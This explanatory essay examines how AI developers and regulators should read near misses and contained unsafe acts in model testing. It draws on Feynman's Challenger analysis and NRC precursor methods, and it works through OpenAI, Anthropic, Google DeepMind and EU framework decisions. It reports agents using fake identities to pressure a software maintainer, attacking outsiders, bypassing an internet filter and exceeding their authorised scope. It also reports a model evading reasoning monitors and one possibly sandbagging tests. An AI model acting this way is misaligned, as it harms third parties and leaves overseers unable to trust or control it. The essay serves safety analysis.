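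Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect. A Newswise release describes a 2011 study by the same two researchers and Matthew Cronin. Members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters decided whether to buy flood insurance. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

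These were choices in invented scenarios, and people may behave differently when their own homes are at stake. In *Close encounters*, Dillon cites a study of real evacuations in South Carolina in 1996. People evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed the state, but this false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

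### Disasters that didn't happen and disasters that almost did

The same near miss can make people more or less careful, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, compared two interpretations in scenarios about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the later danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern was the same across levels of real expertise.

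Dillon distinguishes between resilient and vulnerable near misses. In a resilient near miss, people take the escape as a sign that the system is robust, while in a vulnerable one they notice how easily it could have failed. The terms describe how people see an event, so two people can put the same event in different categories.

Whether a near miss warns or reassures people seems to depend on details about possible harm. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants about earlier near misses, then presented all of them with a hurricane threat. People who heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard about none, or about one with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but didn't change their appetite for risk.

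An accurate incident report can encourage either interpretation. A report on AISI's incident could stress the shutdown within an hour of the alert or the three days of unauthorised actions before it. The experiments suggest that readers who learn only about the quick response will want weaker precautions than readers who learn about the three days. A report should include both facts and explain what would have had to go differently for someone to be harmed.

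Managers can also affect whether staff recognise a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study in which NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety over other goals, such as efficiency, and when a project seemed more significant. At an AI developer, staff under pressure to finish a test before a launch may record a blocked attack as a normal result.

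### When damage looks like a safety margin

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints in the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rings and leaked past them, but those shuttles had returned safely. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman criticised officials for taking the earlier flights as evidence that the next one would be safe.

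On one earlier flight, the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

Feynman compared this to a bridge designed to carry three times the expected load without damage. If a beam cracks under the expected load, the design has failed, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through. The bridge has no safety factor, because the extra strength was supposed to prevent any cracks. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, so the erosion was a sign that the engineers didn't understand how the joint behaved.

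The damage also varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood. NASA predicted erosion with a curve fitted to scattered data, and some measurements were twice the predicted value. Nothing ruled out erosion three times as deep on the next flight. Gas had also leaked past rings that had eroded only partly or not at all, so erosion depth wasn't a reliable measure of how close a ring was to failing.

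Suppose a test environment has three barriers, and an agent gets past two before the third stops it. If the designers expected the first barrier to hold, an evaluator would be mistaken to treat the third as proof of a comfortable margin. The first two failed for reasons that need investigating, and the same reasons might apply to the third.

Organizations can also loosen their standard for failure, as NASA did with the shuttle's main engines. America's aviation regulator, the FAA, counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. After finding cracks in many blades, NASA counted only a completely broken blade as a failure. It argued that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights. Feynman accepted that this might be true, but asked how well anyone knew it. An AI developer would do something similar if it first promised that no agent would reach the internet, then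 counted only successful attacks as failures.

Challenger is a selective example, because people study warnings that were followed by disasters much more than warnings that weren't. Many organisations tolerate small faults for years without an accident, so a fault alone doesn't prove that disaster is likely. But the claimed safety factor that Feynman criticised would have been just as baseless if Challenger had landed safely.

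### A calculation with invented starting figures

Expected harm per run combines the two effects of a contained act:

expected harm = rate of attempts × chance that the barrier fails.

To see how test results should change this figure, an evaluator needs starting estimates and a measure of how firmly to hold them. A beta distribution provides both. Beta(a, b) has an average of a / (a + b) and carries about as much weight as having already seen a events and b non-events. To update it, the evaluator adds new events to a and new non-events to b.

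Suppose the evaluator believes that a model attempts an attack on an outsider in 1 of every 1,000 runs, a Beta(1, 999) prior, and that the barrier fails against 10% of attempts, a Beta(1, 9) prior. These invented figures give an expected rate of 1 harmful attack per 10,000 runs.

A test now produces attempts in 10 of 122 runs, and the barrier stops them all. The estimated rate of attempts rises to 11/1,122, or 0.98%, while the estimated chance that the barrier fails drops to 1/20, or 5%. Expected harm rises to 4.9 attacks in 10,000 runs, almost five times the original figure, because the rate of attempts increased by a larger factor than the barrier's chance of failure decreased.

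| Situation | Rate of attempts | Chance the barrier fails | Harmful attacks per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.1% | 10% | 1 |
| After ten separate attempts, all stopped | 0.98% | 5% | 4.9 |
| After the same ten, counted as one event | 0.18% | 9.1% | 1.6 |
| Attempts already known to occur in 10% of runs, before the test | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| Attempts already known to occur in 10% of runs, after ten stopped attempts | 10% | 5% | 50 |

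The ten attempts might not be independent, since one agent was responsible for most of the actions in AISI's incident. If the evaluator counts all ten as one event, expected harm still rises, but only by a factor of 1.6.

If the evaluator already knew that attempts occurred in 10% of runs, the result is reassuring. Ten attempts in 122 runs are close to what that rate predicts, so the only new information is that the barrier held each time, which halves the expected harm. The model is still far more dangerous in this case, with 50 harmful attacks expected in 10,000 runs, so a reassuring result doesn't necessarily make the situation acceptable.

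The good and bad news cancel out at a starting estimate between these cases. If the evaluator's initial belief about the attempt rate is Beta(1, 26), which has a mean of 3.7%, ten stopped attempts in 122 runs leave expected harm almost unchanged.

The result also depends on how firmly the evaluator held the original belief. Beta(1, 999) has the weight of 1,000 runs, so the new estimate is only 0.98%, far below the 8.2% rate in the test. If the evaluator had started from the same 0.1% rate but given it the weight of only 100 runs, expected harm would have risen about 23-fold.

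The calculation assumes that every harmful attack is equally serious and that the barrier's strength is unrelated to how often the model attempts one. The second assumption would be wrong if a model attacked mainly when it had noticed a weak barrier. The barrier would then fail at a higher rate than the average.

### The case for reassurance

A developer can give good reasons to welcome a contained unsafe act. The purpose of a test is to find dangerous behaviour while few people are exposed to it. The model had the same tendencies before the test, so the test revealed the danger rather than creating it. Without the test, the developer might have learned about the problem only after thousands of customers were using the model.

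Stopped attempts are also valuable evidence of how well barriers work. Engineers can script imitation attacks, but a capable model may try something they didn't think of. A barrier that stops ten unscripted attempts has passed a test that would be hard to arrange on purpose.

Layered defences are supposed to cope when one layer fails. If the public treats every stopped attempt as a scandal, developers have a reason to test less, monitor less closely or keep quiet. The developer with the poorest monitoring would then report the fewest incidents and look the safest.

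The fivefold rise in expected harm assumes that nobody changes the system after the test, but discovering an unsafe act also makes it possible to fix the weaknesses it reveals. With attempts in 0.98% of runs, improving the barrier so that it failed only 1% of the time would bring expected harm back to about its original level. A still better barrier would make the system safer than people had believed before the test.

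These are strong arguments for running tests and publishing incidents, but weaker arguments for releasing the model. The original ten stopped attempts provide no direct evidence about the improved barrier. The developer would need about 299 independent attempts without a breach to support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Until then, the incident remains a warning about the model, though it reflects well on the testing programme.

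### When a stopped attempt should reassure

A contained unsafe act justifies real reassurance about a system when it meets four conditions.

If the evaluators expected such attempts, the attempts don't raise the estimated danger of the model. Evaluators should write down the rate they expect before the test, because it is easy to believe afterwards that the result was predictable. AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people as one did in July, so that part of the incident doesn't meet this condition.

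Containment is more reassuring when someone designed the barrier to stop the unsafe acts. A firewall that blocks an outgoing connection has worked as intended. In AISI's incident, the maintainer's refusal and the alert about Tor both helped, but AISI had designed neither to contain its agents. If the evaluator in the calculation does not count the ten stops as evidence that the barrier works, the barrier's estimated failure rate stays at 10% and expected harm rises almost tenfold.

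**Independent testers have tried to defeat the barrier.** Ten stopped attempts are too few to prove that a barrier is reliable, since its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Outside testers are also more likely to try routes that the barrier's designers overlooked. Anthropic's check of its live monitors doesn't meet this condition because the company ran the check itself.

**It would hold against a stronger model.** By AISI's account, none of its technical barriers in July met this condition. If the next model got past the barrier in the calculation 10% of the time instead of 5%, expected harm would be almost ten times the starting figure, even if attempts became no more common. Some barriers should hold up better, such as a network with no physical connection to the internet, because they don't depend on a monitor understanding what the model intends.

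According to Feynman, the FAA was considering a similar approach to cracked turbine blades in the 1980s, with rules that would give credit for the time a crack takes to grow into a fracture. The credit would require careful analysis with known models, a known range of experience, and thoroughly tested materials. The shuttle's engines met none of these requirements. AI developers are in a similar position whenever a new model has abilities no earlier model had, because their experience with the old barriers may no longer apply.

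### How nuclear regulators measure a near miss

"Almost happened" is a vague phrase, and people can use it to exaggerate a trivial event. For an event at a nuclear power plant, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged, given the event and any equipment failures that came with it.

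The calculation uses an event tree, a diagram that branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail. *An interpretation of accident precursor data*, a conference paper from the NRC, explains that the events studied are parts of possible accident sequences that further failures could have completed. The staff therefore ask how likely those failures were.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside electricity supply and one backup generator fails to start, but a second one works and the plant shuts down safely. With invented figures, the second generator would fail 2% of the time, and operators would then have a 5% chance of failing to restore power before the core was damaged. The conditional probability of core damage, given the power loss and the first generator's failure, is 2% × 5%, or 1 in 1,000. The main difference between this calculation and a record of the safe shutdown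 is that the calculation includes the chance of the second generator failing, even though it worked.

The NRC calls an event a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. It also counts faults that did not lead to any event. If a safety system is out of order for a month, staff calculate how much that raised the probability of core damage over the month, even if nobody needed the system.

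The programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Its first major report, published in 1982, analysed events from 1969 to 1979. The programme mainly aimed to estimate the risk from all operating American nuclear plants together, since any one plant has too few serious events to reveal a trend. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* web page has a public database of every precursor since the programme began.

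The NRC screens out most event reports before full analysis, which keeps minor faults from hiding the serious ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* describes this screening for the 2013 financial year. Only 52 items, about one in nine, passed the first two screens, and analysts then removed eight of those.

An older NRC report counted 138 precursors in ten years. If each had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, the expected number of accidents would have been about 0.014. A decade without an accident would therefore not show that the warnings were false. The last significant precursor in the report occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. The NRC has aimed for no significant precursors in a year, a target that lets it judge performance without waiting for an accident.

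### What the method would need for AI tests

Evaluators would first have to choose an outcome equivalent to core damage, such as malicious code running on an outsider's computer. They would then need an event tree for each way of reaching it, with a failure probability for every barrier.

Suppose an agent submits malicious code to a public software project in a test with no live monitoring. The figures here are invented. The maintainer has a 20% chance of approving the code. If it is approved, there is a 50% chance that users install it before anyone notices the problem, and if they do, there is a 50% chance that it works on at least one computer. The probability of harm, given the submission, is therefore 5%, whether or not the maintainer in the actual incident refused the code.

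The NRC's thresholds wouldn't transfer to this case, because malicious code on one computer is much less serious than a damaged reactor core. Evaluators would need to set a separate threshold for each kind of harm in advance.

The probabilities would be harder to find than the thresholds. Nuclear analysts can draw on decades of records about pumps and generators, while most AI barriers are new. Evaluators could estimate some of the probabilities by replaying old transcripts through new monitors, hiring outsiders to attack a test environment, and asking consenting maintainers to review harmless code with planted faults. AISI's simulation of the July incident already measures how often several models attempt an attack under one set of conditions.

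Unlike generators, models also adapt. A model that fails at one barrier may look for a way round it, and the skill that gets it past one reviewer may get it past the next. In that case, multiplying the barriers' separate failure probabilities will make harm look less likely than it is. Evaluators would have to estimate each barrier's chance of failing given that the model has beaten the earlier ones.

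They would also have to repeat the calculation for every major new model. If a more persuasive and careful model raised the three probabilities in the example to 40%, 80% and 90%, the chance of harm would rise from 5% to 29%. The same incident would then be about six times as serious a warning about the new model as about the one that caused it.

The NRC's treatment of faults without events would be especially useful for AI tests, because evaluators can discover a mistake, such as leaving an internet connection open, long after they made it. Suppose a connection is accidentally left open for 100 runs, and the model has a 0.1% chance of attempting an attack in each run. Suppose also that an attempt has a 50% chance of causing harm with the connection open and a 5% chance with it closed. The mistake then raises the chance of at least one harmful attack across the 100 runs from about 0.5% to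 4.9%. An evaluator should record the mistake as a precursor even if the model never used the connection.

Nuclear plants have to report many of their faults, and the NRC can compare them because it analyses all the reports. AI evaluators would need a similar central analysis, since a single developer may see only a few serious incidents a year. Britain's planned rules on reporting AI incidents and near misses could supply some of the data, but only if they cover failed attempts and faulty test environments as well as attacks that did harm.

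The NRC also uses precursors as a partial check on its accident models. If a real event follows a path that analysts had left out of their event trees, the models are incomplete, however unlikely that event was to end in disaster. AISI's agents took an unexpected path of this kind when they used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. Even if the remaining barriers would almost certainly have prevented harm, evaluators would have had to add that path to their event tree.

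## How do safety frameworks turn a partial result into a decision?

The NRC counts an event as a precursor when its calculated probability of leading to core damage exceeds a preset threshold. AI safety frameworks also set thresholds in advance, but mostly as descriptions of what a model could do, so someone has to judge whether a test result fits the description. This judgement is fairly easy after a reliable end-to-end success and much harder after a partial one. The decision then depends on whether the framework has an alert threshold, who makes the judgement, and what they assume when the evidence is unclear.

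### Four sets of rules

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

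OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. Management makes the final decision, and new data can lead to a reassessment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped two lower levels, Low and Medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary, concedes that they could be called non-functional, since every new model was at least Low and everyone agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models, but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous different models were. An alert threshold has a similar purpose. OpenAI sets scores on its automated tests that indicate a model may have reached a level, but it doesn't say how far below the level to set them.

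The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests, with an explicit alert threshold, to flag models that may reach one before the next round of testing. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for one of the cyber levels. Google concluded that the model had not reached the level but that a later revision might do so within months. In response to this partial result, it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards, but did not apply the full restrictions.

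Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions tied each capability threshold to stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it didn't have them. It no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published Risk Reports, in which the company makes its case about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic said it made the change partly because some models had come close to a threshold and its tests couldn't settle whether they had crossed it.

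The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter define their own levels of risk and decide whether each risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin to account for abilities that improve after a test, weak elicitation, and safeguards that might fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead.

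| Rules | What triggers action | Alert threshold or margin | Who decides | What follows from an unclear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Warning scores on automated tests, at no stated distance | Management, advised by an internal group | More tests, or treatment as if the model had reached the level |
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds and the case made in a Risk Report | No fixed numerical margin | The company's leadership | A written judgement, sometimes with precautionary safeguards |
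| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Alert threshold | Internal governance bodies | More frequent tests and faster work on safeguards |
| EU code | Risk levels that the developer defines | Margin required, but the developer chooses its size | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | The margin should count the uncertainty against the model |

In all four cases, the developer is the first to judge its own model, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The EU's arrangement differs mainly in that an outside body has the power to question that judgement.

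### How far below the danger level should the alert be?

The gap between the alert threshold and the capability threshold has to be large enough for the developer to finish testing and put safeguards in place before a model becomes dangerous. If capability grows steadily, the gap is

2^(time needed / doubling time).

Suppose that capability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for cyber time horizons in February 2026, and that testing and response take 6 months. Capability then grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, in that time, so the alert has to be set at about 41% of the dangerous level. If the dangerous level were a time horizon of 40 hours, the developer would have to act at 16.5 hours.

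| Doubling time | Gap if testing and response take 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 3.8 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |

Faster progress makes an old margin too small. A developer that chose a gap of 1.7 when the doubling time was 8 months would have only about 3.5 months to respond if the doubling time fell to 4.7 months.

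The time needed also includes the interval between tests. If a developer tests every three months, a model could pass the alert threshold the day after a test, so the developer should allow for nine months instead of six, which requires a gap of 3.8. If the tests draw out only half of what a determined attacker could, the gap has to double to about 7.5.

A large gap is useful only if evaluators can measure capability at the alert level. The longest cyber task that AISI described in May 2026 would take an expert 12 hours, so evaluators would have had to extrapolate to judge whether a model had reached 16.5 hours. The assumption of steady growth may also fail, because a single release can cross the whole gap, as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy suggests.

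In biology, the calculation is hard because nobody has a comparable doubling time for how much models help novices, and laboratory trials lag well behind the latest models.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how testing tracks a danger that grows over time. In the model, evaluators may underestimate how dangerous the best systems are, or notice late that a system has crossed a threshold. Uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and competition between developers make both problems worse.

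The margin must be larger when tests are likely to miss that a model has passed the alert. Suppose a developer tests every three months, and each round has a 50% chance of detecting this. Two rounds in a row then have a 25% chance of missing it. Those two rounds add six months to the time needed, so a gap of 2.4 would have to grow to 5.9. Better tests can therefore substitute for a larger margin, without forcing the developer to restrict weaker models.

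### From a precaution to a Critical rating in seven months

OpenAI has no formal alert threshold for cyber security, but in 2026 it made decisions somewhat as if it had one. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking became OpenAI's first general-purpose model to get safeguards for High cyber capability, according to the *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said OpenAI was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cyber security and biology. That wording lets OpenAI apply the safeguards without claiming that the models have crossed the threshold. OpenAI had first given GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, a precaution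 that the framework doesn't mention.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion. OpenAI then paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. The framework requires these development safeguards at the Critical level, and OpenAI introduced them more than three weeks before it decided that Astra had reached that level.

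It made that decision on 1 September. Some of the evidence came from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. While attacking them, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it built a complete attack that used a web page to run commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user administrator access.

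This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't match every word of the threshold. The first of the framework's two definitions requires attacks of all severity levels on "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI described expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system. The model had also solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges. OpenAI decided that the partial evidence was enough, against its own commercial interest. AISI's later results on Zero Energy suggest that it was right.

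Two days later, OpenAI released Astra. A Critical rating doesn't prohibit a release if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that they did. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through its Daybreak programme.

Going from "cannot rule out" to release took 27 days. If a developer can respond that fast, the gap in the calculation only has to be a factor of about 1.14 at a doubling time of 4.7 months. But OpenAI had already been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February. It had seven months' notice of the Critical level from the High level, slightly more than the six months in the example.

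OpenAI's framework is less clear about how good the safeguards had to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objects that the framework isn't "much of a commitment" because its rules on safeguards don't state a level of assurance. The objection applies to Astra's release. The model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, so about one in 12 got past that layer of protection. Other layers would have stopped some of those, but the framework doesn't set a limit on the share that can get past all the layers.

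OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack anyone on its own initiative. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That was a real improvement, but OpenAI had modelled the test closely on an incident it already knew about, and AISI's simulation later in September showed that Astra was not always as restrained elsewhere.

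### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI also stopped work several times because of what its models had done under test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the company's added urgency in August to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. The company had paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the paused work could run code or reach the internet, and that OpenAI designed its new monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

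OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, until 28 August. It restarted the run once the new security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

The next pause followed a less serious event. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

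The filter's failure was a reason to investigate because OpenAI had meant the filter to hold, even though a message to a chatbot does little damage. NASA should have treated the first eroded O-ring in much the same way.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level, so capability alone doesn't explain the decision. The problem was GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its scope, which the High and Critical levels don't cover because they describe what a model can do.

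OpenAI treated "not reliably", a partial result, as a failure. This demanding standard seems appropriate for a model that can break into well-protected systems, because even if an agent exceeds its limits in only one run in 10,000, a million runs would produce about 100 cases.

These decisions show that a developer will sometimes make a large sacrifice because of a partial result, but not that it will do so next time. OpenAI chose when to stop, wrote the requirements for starting again, and judged whether it had met them.

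### How OpenAI classified and released GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released a successor about seven weeks after news of the shelved model. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model for everyday work, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rated both models Critical in cyber security and High in biology and chemistry. It also rated Astra High in self-improvement, and Astra was the first model with that rating that OpenAI had released to the public.

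Both models went to ChatGPT's paying subscribers, with stricter default limits on risky cyber requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts in an internal test on recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found that the new Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. But it solved none of Irregular's 15 hardest challenges.

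The cheaper model scored 50.5% on the browser test, nearly as high as Astra, at a quarter of the price. The Critical level now applied to an everyday model, eleven weeks after it had applied to an exceptional one.

Buyers get GPT-6.2 Astra with its refusals in place, and OpenAI planned to offer a version with fewer cyber refusals only to a small, separately approved group called Daybreak Red. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* therefore went too far in concluding that OpenAI had put on open sale what it had restricted to approved security teams two weeks earlier, and that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. The earlier product was apparently GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model launched on 5 November. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged that the public models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

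PYMNTS would be right about any attacker who got past the refusals. The two models were at first easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI tightened their refusals. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The release therefore depended on safeguards, some of which had weakened while the model's cyber skills had grown.

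### Significant help, but below the threshold

By contrast, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It reached this conclusion even though it wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It later reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5.

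The two statements can both be true. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert team has a 1% chance of making a novel weapon without a model and a 3% chance with one. The model has tripled the team's chances, which is significant uplift, but the team still fails 97% of the time. The model may speed up reading, planning and troubleshooting, while the experts still have to do the hardest step themselves.

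A rise in a team's chance of success from 1% to 3% may or may not cross a threshold, depending on whether the threshold concerns the size of the improvement or the resulting chance of success. Even if 3% is low enough to stay under the second kind of threshold, that isn't fully reassuring, because one success could cause enormous harm. The rise adds two expected successes for every 100 teams that try, though few groups have the necessary people and money.

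Anthropic and OpenAI also started from different assumptions. In August, OpenAI asked whether it could still show that Astra was below the Critical level, and acted when it couldn't. For CB-2, Anthropic asked whether the evidence showed that the model had crossed the threshold. When a model has strong but incomplete abilities, the evidence can easily be too weak to show either.

Anthropic had already used the more cautious assumption in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had reached an earlier threshold for help with weapons, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. That threshold concerned people with only basic technical training, of whom there are far more.

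Anthropic can block dangerous biology requests even when it finds that a model has not crossed a threshold, and a well-guarded model just below a threshold may be safer than a poorly guarded one above it. But the classification matters if it determines how well the company must protect the model's weights from state attackers.

### Do published reports support the claims?

Outsiders can check a rule-out claim only if the developer explains how its results support it. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies' models often seemed to do well on tests of biology and hacking, but the reports usually didn't explain why those results meant the models were safe. He also argued that the companies had made too little effort to draw out their models' abilities and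 had published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also raise a statistical objection, that many evaluations had too few trials to show a capability was absent. More trials would resolve their objection but not Stein-Perlman's, because a developer could run 10,000 attempts and still not say what score would have worried it.

Developers usually reply that they rely on a body of evidence, including expert opinion, and that publishing every detail of a weapons test could help attackers. Both points are reasonable, but a judgement based on many sources is hard to check unless the developer says how it weighed them, and a developer can state which score would have changed its decision without publishing the test questions.

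The companies have also conceded part of the criticism. Anthropic acknowledged in its new policy that the science of evaluation often can't give a decisive answer. In August, OpenAI withdrew its claim about Astra as soon as the evidence stopped supporting it.

GPT-6.2 Astra's biology rating is a more recent test of such a claim. By rating the model High, OpenAI implied that it was below Critical. The evidence that thezvi summarises from the system card is mixed:

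- On OpenAI's tests for the High level, the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, and on those for the Critical level it made a little progress.
- Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements.
- SecureBio found improvements in some areas and declines in others.
- Two leading experts thought the model was weak overall at coming up with new threats.

The experts' opinion is probably the best support for OpenAI's rating, because inventing a new threat is closer to the Critical level than answering questions is. But there were only two of them, and Sequitur's result points the other way. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, which would make every low score less reassuring. (He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating, but isn't confident that it doesn't.)

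The system card separates the tests that OpenAI uses to assess the thresholds from "additional informational assessments", which include the results from Sequitur and SecureBio. This makes it clear in advance which tests count toward the rating. However, OpenAI can also report a worrying result from an outside group without stating whether it affected the rating.

High is a plausible rating, but these results don't rule out Critical. OpenAI says it is starting to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical biology threshold and is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards. That is a sensible response to an unclear result, but much weaker than its response in August, when the result about Astra's cyber skills was also unclear.

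### What precaution costs

Developers who treat an unclear result as a crossed threshold will sometimes restrict a harmless model. That mistake is usually cheaper than releasing a dangerous one. If wrongly clearing a model costs L times as much as wrongly restricting it, a developer should restrict the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds

1 / (1 + L).

If clearing a dangerous model would be 20 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the developer should restrict any model with more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it would be 100 times as bad, the figure is about 1%. A developer can therefore be justified in restricting a model that probably hasn't crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.3-Codex fits this reasoning well, since the company applied safeguards on weak evidence and could still sell the model.

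However, the burden of a mistaken restriction varies. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. When the monitor flags an action, a ChatGPT user may be able to review it and continue, but a task that a company runs through its own software stops.

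Defenders bear much of the burden when access to a model is restricted. If a security team can't use the model to find a flaw, an attacker may find that flaw a few months later with an open-weight model. Restrictions are therefore most valuable if defenders get access first and use the delay to repair their systems. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is an attempt to do this, although its first group of testers was small.

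Customers and governments may also stop treating a level as a warning if developers declare it early and then release the model anyway with somewhat better safeguards. OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it Critical. By November, at least three of OpenAI's models had the rating, and ordinary paying subscribers could use the two newest. thezvi suggests that OpenAI may need another level above Critical for cyber security, because under the present rules a model can become much more capable without triggering anything new.

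The Critical rating led OpenAI to pause work and tighten its security, but most of these changes were inside the company, where customers wouldn't see them. The threshold will continue to affect OpenAI's decisions only if the company requires stronger safeguards as models move further past it.

In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dates from 2023. Better definitions are overdue, since "hardened" and "sufficiently minimize" leave a great deal to the judgment of the people applying them. But a company that rewrites a threshold as its models reach it can also make the new one more lenient. Outsiders could check for this by applying the old and new rules to the same results, such as the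 August tests of Astra, and comparing the resulting decisions.
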